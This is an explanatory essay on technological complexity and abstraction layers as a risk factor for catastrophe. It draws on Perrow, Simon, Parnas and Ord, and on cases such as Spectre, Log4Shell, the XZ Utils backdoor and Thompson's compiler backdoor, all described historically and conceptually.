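# Technological complexity as a risk factor for catastrophe, and the role of abstraction layers

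## What does it mean to call complexity a risk factor for catastrophe?

In the study of catastrophic risk, technological complexity means the growth of machines, networks and the organisations around them beyond what any one person can understand. Engineers manage this growth by working in layers. A programmer can write for a web browser without knowing how the operating system allocates memory, and the people who write operating systems rarely know how a factory etches chips. The worry is that a society that depends on these layers could fail to notice or fix a serious fault until the damage was enormous. Two groups of writers have developed this idea, one starting from industrial accidents and the other from threats to humanity as a whole, and they use words like "complex" and "risk" in different senses.

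### One web page, many layers

*How the web works*, a tutorial from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, summarises what happens between typing a web address and seeing the page. The browser looks up the real address of the server that holds the site in the domain name system (DNS), a sort of directory. It then asks that server for a copy of the site. The request and the reply both travel under TCP/IP, the rules by which computers pass data across the internet.

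*what-happens-when*, a document maintained by volunteers on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes the same event in more detail. Pressing Enter closes an electrical circuit. A controller in the keyboard filters out the noise of the bouncing switch and turns the press into the number 13, which the computer collects by polling the keyboard about every ten milliseconds. The operating system works out which window should receive it. The browser reads the address, looks for the server's internet address in its own memory, and queries a DNS server if it finds nothing. To send that query, the computer needs the hardware address of the next machine on the local network, and it may have to broadcast a request to get it. To connect to the server, the operating system wraps the data in three successive headers, the first with port numbers, the second with internet addresses and the third with hardware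 addresses. Routers along the way read the destination and pass the packet on. The two machines agree on sequence numbers and an encryption key before the browser requests the page. When the page's code arrives, the browser parses it, builds a tree of its elements, works out where each one goes and paints the result on the screen. The volunteers still ask for help because many details are missing.

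Nobody knows all of this. *Nobody knows how the whole system works*, a blog post by an engineer who once worked at Netflix, extends the same question, a common one in job interviews, to lower-level details such as which radio modulation the laptop's Wi-Fi is using and how the transistors in the chip carry out logic. The engineer's former colleague Brendan Gregg used to ask candidates ever deeper questions until they ran out of answers, to see whether they would admit it. He assumed that everyone runs out. The post also reproduces a 1994 passage by Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, who had heard a sociologist lament that fewer than 20 percent of people know how their telephone works. Bucciarelli wondered whether the sociologist himself knew how the network routes long-distance calls, suppresses echoes, or lets rival companies use the same lines. Arbesman, in *Risk, Resilience,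 and Technological Complexity*, quotes the writer Quinn Norton making the same point about an ordinary Windows desktop. These are anecdotes, but the claim hardly needs a survey, since most people can find the limit of their own knowledge in three or four questions.

### Some terms

An abstraction layer is a part of a system that offers a simple way to use it and hides how it works inside. For example, a driver can use a car's pedals without knowing whether petrol or a battery turns the wheels. A layer's interface is the set of things its users can rely on, such as the voltage of a wall socket and the shape of its holes.

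A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot explain or predict its relevant behaviour. If a boiler fires up at three every Sunday morning, and its caretaker can say neither why nor whether it will do so next week, the boiler is opaque. The tenants' ignorance doesn't count, because they aren't responsible for the boiler. The web example shows only that each person is ignorant of most layers, which is weaker than opacity because every layer could still have someone responsible who understands it. A latent fault is a defect that has not yet caused a visible failure, like a flat spare tyre in the boot of a car.

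Two more terms come from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used them to argue that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises the first, interactive complexity, as the potential for unplanned interactions between parts that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. For example, using a kettle and a heater together might trip a circuit breaker and cut power to a freezer in the garage, which an electrician once wired to the same circuit, so that the food thaws over the weekend. The second term is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance in one part reaches others quickly, with little slack for anyone to step in. A traveller with thirty minutes between flights has a tightly coupled itinerary. *Normal Accidents*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare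 Research and Quality, emphasises that a tightly coupled process, once started, must finish within a certain period.

Tight coupling and interactive complexity can occur separately. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives a dam and a university as examples. When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what went wrong, but they cannot stop the failure from making other parts fail. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or retract a bad decision. Dulac and colleagues write that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. That may often be true, but the dam suggests that it isn't always.

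### Complicated and complex

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. A complicated system is intricate and hard to understand, but people can largely work out its behaviour from its parts and the predictable relations between them. The paper's example is a jet engine, taken from *Governing Complexity* (Kreienkamp and Pegram, 2020). In a complex system, interactions among the parts produce emergent behaviour, which nobody could predict from the parts alone. A small change can have a large effect, a large change can do very little, and a disruption in one place can cascade into others. Ecosystems and economies are standard examples. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* adds insect colonies and financial markets, where patterns appear without a central controller designing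 them.

The difference matters because it affects whether specialists can make up for the gaps in each other's knowledge. If the web were merely complicated, a group with one specialist for each layer would understand the web page, even though no one person knows all of it. With a complex system, the whole group can still be surprised, because the behaviour in question falls outside every specialist's field. Real technology is probably a mixture. Loading one page is mostly complicated, whereas millions of machines retrying a failed request at the same moment, and so overloading the recovering server, looks more like the complex case.

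The jet engine is an imperfect example of a technology that is predictable from its parts. According to *The Aviation Paradox*, regulators and manufacturers never found a general method for predicting the reliability of complex technologies. They learned slowly, from the service record, how one specific airframe design behaves, and then worked hard not to depart from it. Anyone with a fundamentally different design would have to start almost from the beginning, as Concorde illustrates. "Predictable from its parts" therefore describes a mature aircraft better than a new one, and some of the predictability comes from decades of flying. More sophisticated technology is also not always more complex. *Accidents, Normal* classes the jet engine as less complex than the piston engine.

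### Catastrophe, hazard and vulnerability

Arnscheidt and colleagues define global catastrophic risk as the risk of a catastrophic loss of life and well-being on a global scale. They suggest a rough threshold of a tenth of humanity dying, which today would mean over 800 million people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets a much lower bar, counting several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order as catastrophic. So even if complexity could cause a catastrophe by the second definition, the death toll might be only a hundredth of what the first requires.

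An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Toby Ord describes it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, while Nick Bostrom's older definition, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) reproduces, covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview about his book *The Precipice*, Ord says the catastrophe happens when that potential is lost, which may be well before people die. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term because applying it requires judging which outcomes are as bad as extinction.

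A hazard is an event or process that can be the proximate cause of harm, such as an asteroid impact or a new virus. Vulnerability is the property of a system that determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard produces. Risk depends on both, but early work on global catastrophe often looked only at hazards. The number of air passengers doubled from two to four billion a year between 2000 and 2019, for example, so the same virus would now travel further. In the framework that Arnscheidt and colleagues build from these terms, complexity largely contributes to vulnerability. They list humanity's reliance on systems that "no individual human fully understands" as one of three trends that increase vulnerability, alongside growing interconnection and shrinking diversity.

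### Ord's risk factors

The word "risk" can mean the cause of an unwanted event, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its consequences. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* has examples of each. Calling complexity "a risk" could mean any of these, so Ord's term "risk factor" is more exact. Ord uses "existential risk" for a threat that could itself destroy humanity or its potential, as an asteroid could. A risk factor is a condition that raises the total probability of such destruction, whether or not it could cause it alone. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) sets out the second half of his definition, which is that a risk factor may also reduce our ability to respond to a catastrophe. Complexity fits this half well, because a society that cannot diagnose faults in its own technology responds badly to emergencies of every kind.

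Ord measures a factor by imagining it gone:

contribution of a factor = P(existential catastrophe) − P(existential catastrophe if the factor were absent)

His example in the 80,000 Hours interview is war between great powers. He puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, which he calls a subjective estimate, and guesses that eliminating any chance of such a war would cut that risk by a tenth. On these figures, great-power war contributes one in sixty, or between one and two percentage points. He estimates that asteroids contribute far less, even though a great-power war need not kill everyone.

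Contributions of this kind overlap, so they do not add up to the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening and requires both a war and a hidden fault in shared software. Removing either one would lower the risk by the full 2 percentage points, so the two contributions sum to 4 points, twice the actual risk.

The test is harder to apply to complexity than to war. It is fairly clear what a century without great-power war would look like. A century without complex technology would have no telescopes to find asteroids, no vaccine industry, and not enough food, since most people now depend on industrial agriculture to stay alive. Complexity as a whole might even lower existential risk, which would make it what Ord calls a security factor. The test only makes sense for marginal changes in complexity. "Complexity is a risk factor" is best read as the claim that existential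 risk would fall if people got roughly the same services from systems with fewer hidden dependencies and better fallbacks.

Ord also worries that the concept of a risk factor is too easy to apply. Nearly everything people already care about affects existential risk somehow, so they could shift effort from specific, neglected dangers to general good works. Complexity is such a broad factor that people could easily make this mistake with it.

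### The argument in five claims

1. People build on layers they do not understand.
2. Faults and interactions between parts therefore escape notice.
3. Critical systems share layers, so failures spread from one to another.
4. Society may lack the knowledge, time or fallback to repair them.
5. The harm could reach catastrophic scale.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on separating the steps of arguments about AI in the same way. They say that the first failure, its spread, the failure of the safeguards and the loss of any way to recover each need their own explanation, and that evidence for one step is not evidence for the others.

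The first claim is close to certain, for the reasons that the web page illustrates. The second, that faults therefore escape notice, doesn't follow from the first alone. One reader of *Nobody knows how the whole system works* replied that people only need to know how a layer is supposed to behave, and that when it behaves differently they report it to someone who does understand it. Where that is true, their ignorance reflects the division of labour and doesn't by itself hide faults. The second claim also requires faults that this reporting would miss, such as one that doesn't visibly change how a layer behaves, or one that sits between two layers where neither group of experts is looking.

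Hidden faults can also stay local, as in the university, which absorbs nearly all of its many surprises. The third claim requires shared dependencies, and Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment to show their effect. If a hundred ladders leaning against a wall are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all fall at once. Sharing dependencies protects against small shocks but increases exposure to large ones, and a long record without small failures is no evidence about the risk of a large one.

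Even then, people may be able to repair the damage. In March 2021 a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade income. The disruption spread widely, but the cause was obvious, and crews freed the ship. For the fourth claim to hold, the cause must be obscure, or the damage must grow faster than people can repair it, or the older methods must no longer be available. Arnscheidt and colleagues think the last of these is common, because infrastructure and knowledge for older methods disappear as new ones take over. They follow the researcher David Manheim, who has argued that technological development may itself make civilisation fragile.

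Knowledge of a system can be dangerously thin even when the stakes are modest. Another reader of the blog post recalls working on an early digital telephone switch in 1977. His team tried to hide a century of analogue telephony behind clean abstraction layers, but failed. The programmers ended up relying on one veteran engineer, George, who would think or consult his binders and then tell them what the old equipment would do next. Losing George would have been a disaster only for the project.

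Large disasters are rarer than the number of dangerous systems would suggest. *Accidents, Normal* gives the example of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Hundreds of chemical plants with the same potential had existed for decades, and the US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. None was, because a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind, a crowd nearby, no warning and a poor emergency response. The death of a tenth of humanity would be around a hundred thousand times larger than Bhopal. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so an argument for an existential outcome must also explain why adaptation and recovery would fail.

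The probability of a chain of claims like this falls quickly with each step. If the first claim is true and each of the other four has an 80 percent chance of holding given the one before it, the chance that all five hold is about 41 percent. At 50 percent per step, it is about 6 percent. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, suspects that people overestimate how likely stories in which several things go wrong are, because each added detail makes the story more vivid while making it less likely. Ord has a related doubt about "double catastrophes". Two independent disasters that each have a one in a hundred chance of happening have a one in ten thousand chance of coinciding, and he finds it hard to get large probabilities from such pairings unless the disasters are correlated.

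Shared layers may be what links the two disasters. If the first disaster caused the second in half of cases, the chance of both would be one in two hundred, fifty times higher than if they were independent. Complexity can also matter without causing the whole chain of events. A war or a pandemic can do the initial damage, with no need for a fault that went unnoticed for years. Complexity then adds to the danger if hospitals, the power grid and the food supply depend on the same few things, and people cannot restore those things quickly.

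## How do abstraction layers let people build what they do not understand?

Large systems would be almost impossible to build without shared layers, so engineers accept the dangers. In 1962, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave a classic explanation of why so many complex things, from living cells to governments, consist of parts made of smaller parts. Part of his explanation is a story about two watchmakers.

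### Hora and Tempus

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, which falls to pieces if he puts it down unfinished to answer the phone. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, for a total of 111 assemblies. When the phone rings, he loses only his work on the current assembly.

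Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption at each part. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of teaching notes for an MIT course on computer systems, works out how long each man takes. If *p* is the chance of an interruption, adding one part takes 1/(1 − *p*) tries on average. Before every try, the watchmaker must have all the previous parts in place, which means rebuilding them after each failure. So the expected number of steps for *n* parts is

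S(n) = [1 + S(n − 1)] / (1 − p), with S(0) = 0

and this adds up to

S(n) = [(1 − p)^−n − 1] / p

Tempus, with *n* = 1,000, needs about 2,316,000 steps. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each assembly of ten, or 1,174 for all 111, so he is almost 2,000 times faster. At one minute a step, Tempus would work day and night for more than four years to finish one watch, and Hora would finish in under twenty hours.

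Simon's published figure for Hora's advantage was about 4,000, which he got by multiplying three ratios. Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies, Tempus loses 20 times as much work per interruption, and Tempus needs some 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes. Saltzer, who credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with spotting the error, says that each ratio is correct but that the second is the wrong one to use. Simon used the work lost per interruption where the calculation needs the work per completed assembly. This hardly matters for Tempus, because nearly all his work is lost. But Hora finishes nine attempts out of ten, and each successful attempt takes ten steps. Simon's product in effect counts only five steps per attempt, the typical loss when the phone rings. That roughly halves Hora's total work and doubles his advantage.

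The mistake doesn't undermine the argument, since the size of the advantage depends on how often the phone rings. If it never rings, Hora is slightly slower because he also has to join the sub-assemblies. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) puts his time at 1,110 minutes, against 1,000 for Tempus. By the formula above, the two men take the same time when there is about one interruption for every 4,800 parts. Building in stable pieces thus takes about 11 percent more work when there are no interruptions, but it saves time overall unless they are very rare.

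In engineering, an interruption might be a mistake, a failed test or a colleague's resignation. Simon also compared problem-solving to opening a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A thief who has to guess the whole combination needs about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. A programmer who can test each piece of software separately gets similar feedback.

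### Near-decomposability

Stable pieces make a system easier to build, but people can understand the finished system only if the pieces also have little effect on one another. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and only weakly between subsystems. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends only on their aggregate behavior, so their internal details matter little.

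His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature has evened out across the whole building. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperature will change. An interface serves a similar purpose by providing the small amount of information that neighbouring components need.

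A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, and if any part could affect any other, an engineer might have to check them all. Each of Hora's 111 assemblies has only 45 pairs, for a total of 4,995, a hundredth as many. Hora saves this effort by ignoring the 495,000 pairs of parts that belong to different assemblies of ten. He has good reason to ignore them, but if two of those parts do affect each other, nobody will have checked, and Perrow's interactive complexity arises from such interactions.

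Simon thought that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but that such systems are common in nature because hierarchies of stable pieces are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. He also suggested that complex systems that are not hierarchical may largely escape our observation and understanding. If so, the systems we know best would make near decomposability seem more common than it is.

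Simon's argument may also not apply to new technology, because it is about which systems survive, and new inventions haven't yet had to. Saltzer's notes give the early World Wide Web and Microsoft's MS-DOS operating system as examples of designs that started with little or no hierarchy. He also lists drawbacks that Simon left out. A hierarchical design may need more components or rule out a function that people want, and the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. Helbing (2015), in *Responding to complexity in socio-economic systems*, nevertheless recommends making links weaker between units than within them to keep whole societies manageable.

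### Parnas on what to hide

Designers who have to create the divisions themselves need to know where to put them. The computer scientist David Parnas gave an influential answer in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which uses an indexing program as its example. The program reads lines of text and produces every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. For example, "Hidden faults spread" also yields "faults spread hidden" and "spread hidden faults". The program then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order, so that a reader can look up a line by any of its words.

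Parnas thought most programmers would divide this program by steps, as in a flowchart. One module reads the lines, the next makes the shifts, the next sorts them, and the last prints them. These modules all work on the same tables in memory, so every programmer has to know exactly how the tables store the text.

Parnas proposed starting with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and hiding each one in its own module. He called this information hiding. In his version, a line storage module holds the text. Other modules can retrieve, say, the third character of the second word of line 40, but the line storage module hides how it stores that character. The circular shifter gives the same kind of access to shifted lines and hides whether it keeps them in memory or computes them on request. The alphabetiser identifies which line comes tenth in alphabetical order and hides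 when it does the sorting.

Parnas then went through five decisions that someone might later want to change, and asked which modules a programmer would have to alter.

| Decision that changes | If modules follow the steps | If modules hide decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory at once | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing characters four to a unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
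| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of full copies | Circular shift, alphabetising, output | Circular shifter |
| Sorting the whole list in advance | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetiser |

In the right-hand column, a change stays local because no other module relied on what changed. Suppose the text outgrows the computer's memory and a programmer moves half of it to disk. Other modules can still request the third character of the second word of line 40 in the same way and get the same answer, so the programmers who wrote them don't need to know about the move.

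The people who maintain a layer can no longer change anything its interface guarantees. Parnas noticed that his own design revealed too much, which he called a design error. He had specified the order in which the circular shifter lists its lines, though its users didn't need a particular order. That ruled out a version of the shifter that produced the lines already in alphabetical order and left the alphabetiser with nothing to do.

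The evidence is modest, because a good programmer could write the index program in a week or two, and Parnas called his view that the second design is easier to understand a subjective judgement. He also warned that the second design could run much more slowly unless special tools removed the overhead of requests between modules. But his point that both designs could produce exactly the same running program doesn't depend on measurement. In that case, the divisions would matter only to the people who write, change and try to understand the code.

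### From a line of code to a circuit

Even a trivial instruction relies on several layers of this kind. An example is the line `total = price + tax;` in the programming language C, where all three variables are ordinary 32-bit whole numbers, which can be no larger than 2,147,483,647.

A program called a compiler translates the line into instructions for a particular type of processor. The rules of C guarantee that `total` will be the sum of the price and the tax, provided that the sum fits. If it is too large, they guarantee nothing. The rules also don't specify how the processor gets the result. If the compiler can determine that the price is 100 and the tax is 20, it may write in 120, and the program then does no addition when it runs.

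The next layer is the instruction set, the list of operations that a processor offers to software. RISC-V is an openly published example. Its *Introduction* describes it as the software-visible interface to many different implementations, so a cheap chip and a fast one can run the same program. The programmer sees 32 registers, which are small slots for numbers, and a program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, according to RISC-V's *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1*. On a 64-bit RISC-V processor, the compiler would probably turn our line into an instruction named `addw`. The specification guarantees that `addw` adds the 32-bit values in two registers, throws away any overflow and stores the result in a register (RISC-V, 2024). Adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 therefore gives −2,147,483,648. The specification guarantees that the time this takes doesn't depend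 on the numbers only if the chip has a certain extension switched on.

Circuits of transistors carry out the addition using voltages, which vary continuously. Circuit designers make them behave like ones and zeros by following the static discipline, a rule that valid inputs must produce valid outputs. In the example from MIT CSAIL's *Abstraction*, 0 to 0.3 volts counts as a zero and 0.7 to 1 volt counts as a one. An input of 0.5 volts is neither, so the rule doesn't guarantee a valid output. A circuit also needs time to settle, and its designer states how long the output takes to become valid once the inputs are. Until then the output may pass through wrong values. The processor's clock hides these from the layers above by making the next stage wait, as the University of Washington's *Abstractions in digital design* explains.

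Such guarantees still hold when engineers combine small circuits into big ones. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the combined circuit obeys the static discipline if every component does, each input connects to exactly one source, and no path loops back on itself. Without loops, an engineer can order the components so that each receives valid inputs from the ones before it. Someone can then use a 32-bit adder without looking at its transistors. This is much stronger support than most layers have, and nobody has a comparable proof for a bank or a hospital.

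### Pencils, prices and telephones

Societies divide knowledge in a similar way, usually without a designer. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much of the knowledge an economy runs on concerns particular times and places, and that no central planner could collect it. Prices let people benefit from it anyway. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers across the world use less of it, mostly without knowing why the price rose.

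The best-known illustration of the idea is *I, Pencil* (1958), an essay by the American free-market advocate Leonard Read, narrated by a pencil. Read argues that nobody knows how to make a pencil from scratch. Loggers, graphite miners and factory workers each know only a small part of the process, as does the president of the pencil company.

A price is a much more limited interface than an instruction set. A pencil manufacturer can see from it what graphite costs today, but nobody guarantees that graphite will be available next year. Economies are also only roughly decomposable. Simon believed that the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other commodities and some broad averages, but he made an exception for consumption, which is strongly linked to most other sectors.

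Engineers deliberately divided knowledge in the internet's naming system. Saltzer's example is a computer named ginger.lcs.mit.edu. A central body created "edu" and let someone else hand out names within it. That person created "mit" and left the names inside it to MIT's network group, which delegated "lcs" to someone else. That person could choose "ginger" and be sure that no other computer had the same full name. This let hundreds of millions of computers have unique names without anyone keeping a complete list.

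Louis Bucciarelli's question about whether anyone knows how their telephone works shows that "how it works" has several meanings, a point the pencil example leaves out. *Nobody knows how the whole system works* quotes the passage, in which he starts with knowing how to dial and moves on to the physics of a diaphragm that moves a coil in a magnetic field. He then goes beyond the network's engineering to the number of operators, the work of repair crews, corporate finance and regulation, all of which affect whether a call gets through. An accountant who knows that the phone company is about to run out of money may predict next month's service better than a physicist who can explain the handset.

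### The case for partial understanding

Arguably, advanced technology could not exist unless people built on things they do not understand, so their ignorance is more than a regrettable side effect of progress. Haldar argues in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* that a theory of a system has to fit in a human brain, and that people make room for it by forgetting what lies underneath. A society that required builders to understand everything they use would have much simpler technology, and its builders would still not understand everything.

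*Towards Critical Abstraction for Software* (Chung, Hayatpur et al., 2026) recounts that programming in the early 1940s meant making connections and setting switches by hand. Languages such as Algol and Cobol, from the late 1950s, reduced the need to deal with each machine's own instructions. People could then write useful programs without learning the hardware, and they didn't have to start again when engineers replaced it.

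Ignorance can even be an advantage. A programmer who knows how the line storage module packs its characters may be tempted to read them directly, and the program will then break when someone changes the packing. Developers can also write software that mostly runs while holding false beliefs about the layers beneath it. *Nobody knows how the whole system works*, by a former Netflix engineer, suggests that many software developers have fundamentally mistaken ideas of how modern processors and operating systems work.

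Chung and colleagues cite Kell, who argues that information hiding produces opaque "islands of functionality" that are hard to combine, and others who ask who gets to decide what each level reveals. These costs are real, but the objections are to particular choices about what to hide, and a programmer could accept them all and still want a compiler. The argument for partial understanding seems right about building things. Whether it is also safe to depend on those things is a separate question, because a system's normal operation is little evidence that anyone could fix it if it failed.

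### When is it safe to rely on a layer?

People can reasonably depend on a layer they do not understand if its interface works as guaranteed, someone else understands the layer, and they can reach that person when the layer fails.

A layer's guarantees have to cover what its users need. If timing is left out of the specification, a processor can follow its specification and still be unsuitable for a program that needs every addition to take the same time. Programmers call a layer a leaky abstraction when its hidden workings affect its users in ways that the interface does not describe.

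Each layer needs at least one person who understands it. In a comment on the same blog post, the technology strategist Simon Wardley describes an executive who never reads code but depends on a chain of managers and developers who can. The executive has delegated attention, but someone in the chain still understands the code, or the understanding can at least be recovered. Wardley worries that AI-written code breaks this chain, though other readers disagree. Haldar cites the computer scientist Peter Naur, who considered a program alive while the people who know why it has its present form are still around, so a program can be dead even if it runs perfectly well. Having one expert per layer is also not enough, because someone has to think about the pairs of parts that the division into layers ignores.

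Even a living expert can't help if nobody can reach them in time. The team that built the digital telephone switch in 1977 could walk to George's office and ask. His knowledge would have helped much less if he had retired, worked for a rival, or been needed by every telephone company in the country on the same afternoon. A programmer on that team also had to connect the new switch to a switchboard from 1894, whose designers must have been long dead. Equipment can outlast everyone who understood it. While it works, nobody has a reason to call the expert, so the last person who understands a layer can retire or die without its users noticing.

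## Why can a fault stay hidden under a layer for years?

A fault that doesn't change a layer's specified behaviour can go unnoticed until something triggers it. Many such faults are possible because an interface describes only some of the ways a layer affects its users.

### Spolsky's law

In his blog post *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), the software developer Joel Spolsky proposed that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky". His main example is TCP, the protocol that delivers web pages and emails complete and in order. It runs on top of IP, which may lose packets, damage them or deliver them in the wrong order. TCP compensates by checking what arrives and resending missing packets.

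Spolsky compares TCP to a company that drives actors from Broadway to Hollywood. Some of the cars crash, and whenever an actor fails to arrive in perfect condition, the company sends his identical twin. The film directors notice only that some actors take a little longer. But TCP can't deliver anything if the network cable is cut, and everything becomes slow when the network is overloaded. To find out why, users then have to learn about the layer that TCP was supposed to hide.

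*Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a reply posted four days later on another programmer's blog, objected that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, and so cannot fail. If the software doesn't match the specification, the software is wrong, but if it matches and people still don't get what they wanted, they picked the wrong abstraction. This correction is fair, and it helps explain why some faults last. Testers can catch software that breaks its specification by comparing the two, but they can't find a problem this way if it lies in something the specification omits.

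### What interfaces leave out

Interfaces often omit how long an operation takes. Spolsky mentions logically equivalent database queries that return the same results, although one takes thousands of times longer than the other. Interfaces also tend to omit how much memory or processing power a layer may use. The AI company Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of software flaws its models have found. One is in dnsmasq, a program that looks up internet addresses for other machines. Certain data could send dnsmasq into an endless loop, so that it used up the processor and stopped answering.

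Interfaces also often leave out what happens when something fails. Some networks let a program treat a file on a distant machine as if it were on its own disk. Spolsky describes a mail system that relied on this to read each user's forwarding instructions. When the distant machine went down, the mail system couldn't find the instructions, so it didn't forward the mail, and a few messages were lost for good. The interface gave the mail system no good way to tell a file that didn't exist from one that was temporarily out of reach.

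Security is probably the hardest property to specify. An interface describes what a layer does when people use it as intended, but a full description of what an attacker could make it do would have to cover uses its designers never imagined.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In 2018, researchers showed that processors could leak secrets while computing every result correctly. When a program reaches a choice that depends on data still on its way from memory, the processor saves time by predicting the outcome and carrying on. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and returns to its earlier state. *SoK* (2021), a study of software defences, explains that this erases every effect a programmer can see, but changes to the cache, a small store of recently used data, can remain. The processor reads data from the cache faster than from main memory, so an attacker who times its reads can work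 out what it fetched.

An archive clerk starts fetching books before checking permits. A visitor without a permit asks for the book whose shelf number is written in a sealed file. The clerk reads the number, brings the book to the desk, notices the missing permit and refuses to hand anything over. The visitor then asks for each book in the public catalogue, and one arrives at once because it is already at the desk. The visitor now knows that its shelf number is the one in the sealed file, even though the clerk never handed over anything forbidden.

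*Spectre Attacks* (2018) describes an attack that the researchers named Spectre. They wrote a small program with a secret in its memory and a second program that read all of the first one's memory. They also broke through the barrier that browsers put around code from web pages. *Penetrating Shields* (2023) places Meltdown, which also became public in 2018, in the same family of attacks.

No test of the processor's answers would have revealed the problem, because the answers were right.

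### Log4Shell

People can also miss a fault because they don't know they depend on the layer that contains it. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep a log of events. In December 2021 it became public that attackers could use one of its features, which looked up information elsewhere, to run their own code on other people's machines. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, had been in the library since 2013, and anyone could have read the code in that time.

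Google (2021) found that about 17,000 packages in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages, depended on the vulnerable component of Log4j. This was 4 percent of the collection, twice the average for security notices about Maven packages, and the median was below 0.1 percent. Google had first reported 35,863 packages, over 8 percent, because the official notice listed two components of Log4j, only one of which turned out to be vulnerable.

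Only about 7,000 of the packages in the original count used Log4j directly. The others inherited it through the packages they used. Log4j was more than one level down in more than 80 percent of the packages, five levels down in most, and nine levels down in a few. A developer whose package had Log4j five levels down had chosen only the first package in the chain, while four other groups of developers had chosen the rest, and only the last group had decided to use Log4j. Many developers who had inherited Log4j also couldn't fix the problem until the packages beneath theirs had been fixed. Maintainers still repaired 13 percent of the affected packages within a week, which Google considered a huge effort.

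### The XZ Utils backdoor

In March 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins to some of his Linux machines through SSH, a standard tool for controlling a computer remotely, were using a lot of processing power. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Somebody had planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a file compression package, and it probably let an intruder in.

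SSH doesn't use XZ directly, but Debian and several other versions of Linux had modified SSH to notify another part of the system when it started, and the library they used for this depended on XZ. Reading the public source code wouldn't have been enough to find the backdoor, because one part of it was only in the packaged releases that Linux distributors download, and most of the rest was disguised as test files. The backdoor also stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools.

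Freund caught the XZ backdoor within weeks rather than years, when the compromised releases had mostly reached only trial versions of Linux. But he wasn't a security researcher, and he found it because one step of the backdoor's code was slow. A faster version might have escaped him, though he had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. The delay that exposed the backdoor was the same kind of timing difference that attackers exploited with Spectre, one that the interface didn't specify.

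### Thompson's compiler

Somebody who compared the packaged release of XZ with the public source could at least have seen that they differed. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a fault that doesn't appear in any source code. The compiler for the language C is itself written in C, so programmers use the existing compiler to build the next one.

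This can harmlessly leave a compiler with information that its source code lacks. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. To add `\v` to the compiler, someone has to write the number 11 into its source code and compile it. The new compiler can translate `\v`, so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The number then appears nowhere in the source, but each later compiler inherits it from the previous one.

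Thompson showed that a backdoor can be passed on in the same way:

1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the program that checks passwords, and makes it accept a secret password as well.
2. Add more code that recognises the compiler's own source, and inserts both additions whenever someone compiles it.
3. Compile once, and then delete both additions from the source.

The source is now clean, but every compiler built from it has the backdoor, and so does every password program those compilers produce. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects against untrusted code. He expected such faults to be harder to detect at lower levels, and almost impossible to detect in the microcode inside a processor.

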